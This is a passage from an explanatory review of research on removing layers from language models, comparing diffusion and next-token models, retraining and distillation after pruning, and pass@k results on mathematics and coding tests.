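The training objective can matter too. A diffusion language model starts from masked or noisy text and fills it in over many passes, instead of writing one token after another. In *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs*, Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues (2026) compared LLaDA, which was trained by diffusion from the start, with Qwen2.5, which was trained to predict the next token, and Dream, which started with Qwen2.5's weights and was then trained by diffusion. In each model, they skipped the layers whose input and output were most similar, but never two neighbouring layers. The table shows GSM8K accuracy.

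| Model | Intact | 2 layers skipped | 4 layers skipped | 6 layers skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B-Instruct | 79% | 75% | 74% | 74% |
| Dream-7B-Instruct | 80% | 73% | 14% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 62% | 51% | 26% | 4% |

With six of its 32 layers skipped, LLaDA kept 94% of its GSM8K score, while Qwen2.5 kept only 6%. LLaDA also kept 97% of its MATH500 score and 83–93% of its scores on two coding tests. The choice of layers explains only part of the gap, since LLaDA kept 77% of its GSM8K score even when the six layers were chosen at random.

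A transformer can lose a few layers without its mathematical ability collapsing. However, the layers Goel and colleagues skipped in LLaDA were mostly in the first 40–60% of the stack, so this result doesn't show that a model can do arithmetic without its deeper layers. If anything, LLaDA depends more on its deeper layers, because its early layers change the residual stream very little and its final layers change it most.

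That pattern fits poorly with the simplest version of the curse of depth. Goel and colleagues found that the residual stream's length rose steeply near the top of all three kinds of model. In LLaDA, the late layers still changed the stream's direction more than the early ones did, so a long stream doesn't necessarily leave late layers with little influence.

The comparison has other weaknesses. LLaDA is the only model of its kind in the study, and it differs from Qwen2.5 in its training data as well as its objective. It also makes repeated passes over the text, which could give it more chances to recover from a missing layer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored only 62% with all its layers, far below the 89% that Shrestha and colleagues measured, so the set-up may not have suited it. Early training seems to matter a great deal, since Dream, which was produced by diffusion training on top of Qwen2.5's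 weights, was almost as fragile as Qwen2.5.

### Why arithmetic would fail first

Lad and colleagues propose that a model works in four overlapping stages, which include both computation and adjustment. The earliest layers join tokens into larger units, such as pieces of a word into the whole word. The next layers build up features of the text, and probes can read more and more from the vectors even though the model gets little closer to predicting the next token. Later layers turn those features into candidate tokens, and the last ones sharpen the choice by suppressing information that has become noise.

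On this account, when a model has just written "32 × 6 =", its middle layers would work out the product and its later layers would score the right number above close alternatives. A multiple-choice question depends less on the later layers if the middle ones already clearly favour one option. Suppose that halfway through the model, option B leads by 2.0 in score, while the right digit in the arithmetic problem leads by only 0.2. If removing some late layers cuts each lead by 0.5, the model still picks B but writes the wrong digit.

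This explains several results better than a loss of reasoning does. Damaged models often choose the right operations but miscalculate, and they also fail to produce short factual answers when they have to write them out. Llama-3.1-8B can fail GSM8K even after a cut that spares its critical layers, 15 and 18, which makes sense if the model needed the late layers it lost to produce exact digits.

Adjustment can't be the whole explanation. Those two critical layers are near the middle of Llama, and removing layers near the middle also did the most damage to sums with one-token answers. Reordering the middle layers lowers scores on GSM8K more than on most other tests, which suggests that these layers build on one another's results, since that is where order matters most. They probably do some of the arithmetic itself. This supports a modest version of the first view, that mathematics needs particular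 computations partway through the model, but not the stronger claim that models reason in their deepest layers.

The curse of depth explains why many late layers make only small changes, and so why a model can lose them and still answer MMLU questions. Only when combined with the idea that exact answers depend on small differences in score, which small contributions can decide, does it also predict that arithmetic should suffer more.

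In ordinary language models, therefore, both tests probably depend on the middle layers, while written arithmetic also depends on later adjustments. Researchers could check this with the one-token sums by training a probe at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B to read the correct digit, then comparing the results with the damage from removing each layer. If the digit is already readable at layer 20 but the model gets the sum wrong without layers 20 to 29, the model still computes the answer but can no longer output it. If the digit becomes readable only at layer 28, the later layers do more of the arithmetic than this explanation implies.

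## Can retraining or more attempts bring the lost abilities back?

A model that gets a sum wrong after losing layers may be unable to compute the answer, or may compute it but output the wrong digit. Retraining can help distinguish these cases. Suppose a short round of training on general text raises the model's score on word problems from near zero to almost its original level. As with healing on MMLU, such brief training could hardly have taught the skill from scratch, so the cut must have disrupted the skill without erasing it.

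This reasoning is weaker when the training consists of word problems, because the model may be learning the skill again. If an ability doesn't return, that is also weak evidence that it is gone, since more training or different data might have brought it back.

### Training on the intact model's answers

Shrestha and colleagues removed about a quarter of the layers from four instruction-tuned models. They then used QLoRA on a single graphics processor to train each cut model on the original model's answers to prompts from either Alpaca or Dolci, a larger dataset of about 90,000 prompts. For models cut using Block Influence and trained on Dolci prompts, the table shows the average share of its original score that each one kept.

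| Model | Seven multiple-choice tests | Four written tests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90.3% | 63.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B-it | 85.9% | 45.5% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 82.1% | 42.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 80.5% | 46.8% |

Llama's 90% becomes about 84% if we count only the part of the score above random guessing. That still leaves a gap of roughly 20 points between the two kinds of test.

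The source of the training answers made a large difference. Llama kept only 32% of its written score after training on Dolci's own answers. More than half of the improvement to 63% came from the news summaries in XSum, where the share kept rose from 7% to 75%. As with Alpaca, this gain probably reflects the style or length of the summaries more than a recovered ability. The share kept rose from 47% to 76% on GSM8K but only from 31% to 39% on MBPP+, one of the programming tests.

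### Word problems come back partway

Shrestha and colleagues also trained the cut models on GSM8K itself, this time adjusting all the weights. The intact models generated eight answers to every problem in the GSM8K training set, which gave about 54,000 training examples. The table compares GSM8K accuracy after the different kinds of training. Llama and Mistral had each lost eight layers, chosen by similarity. Qwen had lost seven, chosen one at a time by testing which removal did the least harm.

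| Training after the cut | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9% | 2.1% | – |
| Alpaca prompts | 57.4% | – | 4.7% |
| Dolci prompts | 60.1% | 51.9% | 18.2% |
| GSM8K problems | 51.5% | 65.2% | 11.3% |
| Intact model, for comparison | 79.3% | 89.4% | 46.1% |

Llama's result with Alpaca is the clearest sign that an ability had survived. Training on Alpaca's general instructions raised the model's score from 0.9% to 57%, so the remaining 24 layers must have held most of what Llama needed for these problems, and the 0.9% was a poor measure of its arithmetic.

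Mistral barely recovered with Alpaca, so the same conclusion doesn't hold for every model. A version of Qwen with layers removed according to Block Influence reached only 18.1% with Alpaca prompts.

Llama and Mistral scored higher after training on Dolci than after training on GSM8K, even though Shrestha and colleagues describe GSM8K training as an especially favourable test of recovery because it matches the test. So the scores these two models reached with GSM8K training can't be the most that their remaining layers allow. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct final answers, later raised Mistral's score to 28.5%. The score stayed near that level for 1,500 training steps, then dropped sharply.

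None of these models returned to its original score, and the arithmetic itself only partly recovered. After fine-tuning, the cut Llama got about 50% of the one-token sums right, compared with 60% for the intact model. Shrestha and colleagues say their results don't show that recovery is impossible.

### Training stops the loops but not the mistakes

The ability to solve competition problems, which need much longer solutions, was harder to restore. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their cut models on either 1,000 or 10,000 problems with worked reasoning. Adjusting all the weights on 10,000 problems worked best. This helped Qwen3-8B considerably after two or three removals, but the model still fell far short of the original. After one removal, the gains were small or inconsistent. The gap between the cut and original models widened as the researchers allowed more thinking.

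The outcome depended heavily on which layers were removed. This table shows Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME24 after LoRA training on the 1,000 problems. Wang and colleagues tried five learning rates, which control how far each training step moves the weights.

| How the layers were removed | One layer, lowest rate | One layer, best rate | Two layers, lowest rate | Two layers, best rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
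| Block Influence | 43.3% | 43.3% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Backwards from the second-to-last | 56.7% | 60.0% | 36.7% | 56.7% |
| LaCo (merging layers) | 16.7% | 26.7% | 6.7% | 16.7% |

After retraining on 1,000 examples, one version missing two of its last layers solved 57% of the problems and scored 93.4% on MATH500, which is a substantial recovery. However, Wang and colleagues chose the best of five learning rates using the same problems on which they report the score, which favours lucky results. This version scored 37%, 27%, 57%, 47% and 20% at the five rates, so luck may have played a large part.

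High learning rates often did harm. After a single removal based on Block Influence, accuracy fell from 43.3% at the lowest learning rate to 16.7% at the highest. The fine-tuning itself may therefore have caused some of the apparent failure to recover. Training the intact Qwen3-8B on the same problems would show how much damage the fine-tuning does.

Fine-tuning almost eliminated the loops described earlier, but the solutions could still be wrong. Before fine-tuning, s1.1-7B with one layer removed correctly found the prime 17 in the problem about n⁴ + 1, then repeated itself. After fine-tuning, it worked through the small primes and settled on 11. It had found that 626 leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 11, but it treated 626 as 5⁴ when it is 5⁴ + 1. It finished without repeating itself, but answered 5 instead of 110.

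The habits of careful reasoning came back more readily than correct answers did, so a model can evidently learn to write "let me check" without getting better at checking. After full fine-tuning, s1.1-7B checked its work between 2.0 and 2.7 times per solution, depending on which layers it had lost, compared with 2.2 times when intact. It also revised earlier steps about as often as it had when intact, but it still divided problems into roughly three to four smaller goals per solution instead of five. Wang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mostly fails to restore these habits, but their figures clearly support that only for the smaller goals.

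### Multiple choice past its threshold

Shi and colleagues found that fine-tuning no longer restored a model's performance on multiple-choice tests after a certain number of layers had been removed. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B after removing 12, 13 or 14 of its 32 layers. Training raised the right answer's score relative to the other options in all three versions, but the right answer could come out ahead at the output again only in the version with 12 layers removed.

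They attribute this to a shortage of layers. In their account, the model needs a certain number of layers to reach an answer, and fine-tuning can improve the remaining layers but can't replace the missing ones. But Gromov and colleagues healed Llama-2 models that had lost over 40% of their layers, and the models still scored well on MMLU. The models and the training differed between the two studies, so the limit could come from the particular cut or from training for only three passes over a fine-tuning set. Much longer training would help show whether the model lacks layers or training.

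### Half the layers and 94 billion tokens

NVIDIA has done retraining on that scale. In *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice*, Sreenivas, Muralidharan and colleagues (2024) reduced Llama-3.1-8B to about 4.5 billion parameters in two ways. One version, Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B-Depth, kept 16 of the 32 layers at full width. The other kept all 32 layers but narrowed them, reducing each vector in the residual stream from 4,096 numbers to 3,072 and the inner width of the feed-forward parts from 14,336 to 9,216.

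They then trained both versions on 94 billion tokens by distillation, in which a smaller model learns to match a larger one's next-token probabilities. They had no access to Meta's original training data, so they first fine-tuned the larger model on about 100 billion tokens of their own data.

This comparison tests depth much better than most, because the two small models have the same number of parameters and received the same amount of retraining. The table shows accuracy before and after alignment, which was further training in mathematics, code, following instructions and preferred styles of answer.

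| Test | Stage | Intact Llama-3.1-8B | 16 full-width layers | 32 narrower layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Before alignment | 65.3% | 58.7% | 60.5% |
| HellaSwag | Before alignment | 81.8% | 73.2% | 76.1% |
| MBPP (code) | Before alignment | 42.3% | 30.7% | 32.4% |
| GSM8K | Before alignment | 48.6% | 16.8% | 41.2% |
| MMLU | After alignment | 69.4% | 61.2% | 59.9% |
| MBPP (code) | After alignment | 72.8% | 60.3% | 65.1% |
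| GSM8K | After alignment | 83.8% | 71.1% | 79.8% |

Before alignment, the shallow model scored within three points of the narrow one on MMLU, HellaSwag and code, but 24 points lower on GSM8K. Removing layers therefore harmed written mathematics far more than removing the same number of parameters from within the layers. Alignment reduced the GSM8K gap to about nine points. Engineers might accept this loss because the shallow model runs at 2.7 times the speed of the original, compared with 1.8 times for the narrow one.

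The MMLU result counts against a strict version of the depth limit that Shi and colleagues propose. After long enough training, a model with sixteen layers kept 84% of the intact model's lead over guessing. The limit they found is more likely a limit of light fine-tuning.

Sreenivas and colleagues removed layers 16 to 31, which appear to include both layers that Nepal and colleagues found critical for mathematics in Llama, 15 and 18. The first paper's charts appear to count layers from one and the second paper from zero, so layer 15 in the second would be layer 16 in the first. After retraining, the model still solved 71% of GSM8K problems, so it must have learned to do that work in other layers. A layer that is critical in the original model therefore need not be the only place where a model of this design can do the work.

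This is much weaker evidence that the original ability survived the removal of layers. Alignment included direct training in mathematics, and a model can learn a great deal from 94 billion tokens. The shallow model may have learned to solve word problems mostly from scratch.

Shrestha and colleagues tested the public version of the shallow model, which NVIDIA released after distillation but before alignment. They fine-tuned it on the intact model's answers to Dolci prompts, and it then scored 23.9% on GSM8K, about half the score of the intact base model. On the one-token sums, the intact model was right 58% of the time and the shallow one 13%, only slightly above guessing. They report that distillation and fine-tuning did not restore this ability.

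The difference between 23.9% and 71.1% must come from the training that followed distillation, since both models started from the same 16 layers. The aligned model might have learned to do the arithmetic within a single pass, or to write out smaller steps, each simple enough for a shallow model. Running the one-token sums on the aligned model would help show which. If it still scored near 13%, its improvement on GSM8K would have come from better use of written steps.

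Two choices may have made the shallow model perform worse than it could have. Sreenivas and colleagues picked the layers to remove by testing the cut model on WinoGrande, whose pronoun questions are a poor guide to which layers matter for mathematics. They also trained both models to match only the larger model's output probabilities. An earlier paper from the same project, *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024), recommends also matching the larger model's internal vectors when many layers have been removed. It also recommends narrowing layers rather than removing them in models of up to 15 billion parameters.

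### One success in many attempts

An ability can also survive as a rare success. A damaged model might solve a problem once in a hundred attempts, which would be nearly invisible in its average score. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model makes n attempts at a problem and c of them are correct, the estimate for that problem is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

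where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. Suppose a model makes 10 attempts and 2 are correct. There are 120 ways to choose three attempts, and 56 of them contain no correct one, so pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 0.53. Pass@1 is only 0.2. Averaging over all the problems gives the model's score, and with a large k this score shows what share of the problems the model can solve at all.

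Wang and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B up to 32 attempts at each AIME24 problem. More attempts somewhat improved the results of models with layers removed, but those missing two or more layers still did much worse than the intact model.

Song and Zheng (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling*, allowed many more attempts, 2,048 at each mathematics problem and 512 at each programming problem, and used no retraining. They mainly studied mixture-of-experts models, in which the feed-forward part of a layer consists of many separate networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has 256 experts in each of its 40 layers and uses eight per token, plus one that every token shares.

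This design let Song and Zheng make three kinds of cut: removing experts, narrowing all the feed-forward networks, or removing whole layers. The table shows results for a nominal 50% cut, averaged over two mathematics and two programming tests. "Problems kept" is the number of problems solved at least once, relative to the intact model's number, and "active parameters" are those the model uses for each token.

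| What was cut by half | Qwen3.6: problems kept | Qwen3.6: active parameters kept | GLM-4.7-Flash: problems kept | GLM-4.7-Flash: active parameters kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 100.6% | 100% | 100.4% | 100% |
| Feed-forward width | 48.4% | 81% | 18.8% | 69% |
| Layers | 9.4% | 59% | 5.4% | 54% |

Removing half the experts made correct answers less frequent without reducing the number of problems the models could solve. GLM's accuracy on a single attempt fell to 76% of its original level, but over many attempts it solved as many problems as before. This is how a disrupted ability can look without retraining. Removing half the layers eliminated almost all correct answers. On the 30 problems of AIME 2026, Qwen gave two correct answers in 61,440 attempts and GLM gave one.

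Those totals are lower than the roughly 61 correct answers expected from guessing random whole numbers from 0 to 999, the range of AIME answers. The shortened models rarely produced even a plausible guess. Most of Qwen's attempts and nearly all of GLM's reached the 8,192-token limit.

Lucky guesses can inflate pass@k. By the same arithmetic, the random program would "solve" about 87% of the AIME problems with 2,048 attempts at each, so a rare correct answer is weak evidence of reasoning. Song and Zheng examined the only correct answer that Qwen, with a quarter of its experts removed, gave to one problem. The solution contained errors of +243 and −243, which cancelled out. Programming tests are much harder to pass by luck, and the models with half their experts kept their scores on those too.

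### When more attempts are useful

Repeated attempts can require a lot of computation. The intact Qwen needed 20 attempts per problem to reach 90% of its AIME result, and the version with half its experts needed 22 to reach the same score. With 80% of its experts gone, it needed 1,319 attempts and about 60 times as many tokens. Someone also has to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones. With 75% of its experts gone, Qwen solved 29 of the 30 problems at least once, but its most common answer was right on only 20, compared with 27 for the intact model.

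Letting each attempt run longer did little for models with missing layers. Song and Zheng doubled the token limit for Qwen with 30% of its layers removed. The average answer grew from 7,806 to 15,443 tokens, but accuracy on a single attempt stayed at about 0.37%. The same change raised accuracy from 66% to 74% when 30% of the experts were missing, because many of those attempts had needed more tokens.

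More attempts also can't help on problems the cut model can no longer solve at all. Song and Zheng calculated what would happen if a cut made correct answers rarer by the same factor on every problem. Under that assumption, Qwen with its feed-forward parts narrowed by 40% would still have solved 92% of the AIME problems at least once, but it solved 63%. The damage was concentrated on particular problems, which an average score can't show.

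Longer answers seemed more vulnerable. Song and Zheng took the LiveCodeBench programming problems that intact Qwen solved on every attempt and split them into halves by the length of its original answers. After they narrowed the feed-forward parts by 30%, accuracy fell from 100% to 65% on the shorter half and to 30% on the longer half. The model's original accuracy can't explain this difference, but the problems with longer answers may also be harder in other ways.

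### Is depth itself to blame?

The 50% cuts differ in severity, so comparing them can't show whether depth matters more than width. All six models kept about half their total parameters, but removing layers also removed attention and left much less computation for each token. Milder cuts to Qwen allow a closer comparison.

| Cut to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Total parameters | Active parameters | AIME problems solved at least once (of 30) |
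|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7 billion | 2.95 billion | 29 |
| 30% of feed-forward width | 25.1 billion | 2.61 billion | 25 |
| 40% of feed-forward width | 21.5 billion | 2.49 billion | 19 |
| 50% of experts, about 30% of width and 10% of layers | 12.5 billion | 2.39 billion | 25 |
| 30% of layers | 24.6 billion | 2.22 billion | 3 |

The last two rows are the most informative. The model missing 30% of its layers solved 3 problems and the mixed model solved 25, even though the first has nearly twice as many parameters in total and only 7% fewer active ones. Size can't explain much of that difference. The number of missing layers is a likelier cause, since the first model had lost 12 of its 40 layers and the mixed model had lost 4.

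Which layers are missing also matters. With two of its 47 layers removed, GLM solved 27 of the AIME problems at least once when a search chose the layers, but only 3 when they came from near the end. The search picked whichever layer raised perplexity least when removed. In experiments by Su and colleagues, a similar search on Wikipedia text left several models scoring near chance on MMLU. A search based on mathematics might have found a less harmful 30% of Qwen to remove.

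None of these models were retrained, so their scores reflect the damage from mismatched layers as well as any need for more layers. The two versions of Llama that Sreenivas and colleagues produced help separate these effects. After 94 billion tokens of retraining, little of the original mismatch should remain, yet the shallow model was still far behind on GSM8K and only slightly behind on the other tests. That suggests having fewer layers puts a model at a disadvantage in written mathematics, although the later recovery to 71% suggests the right training can overcome most of it.
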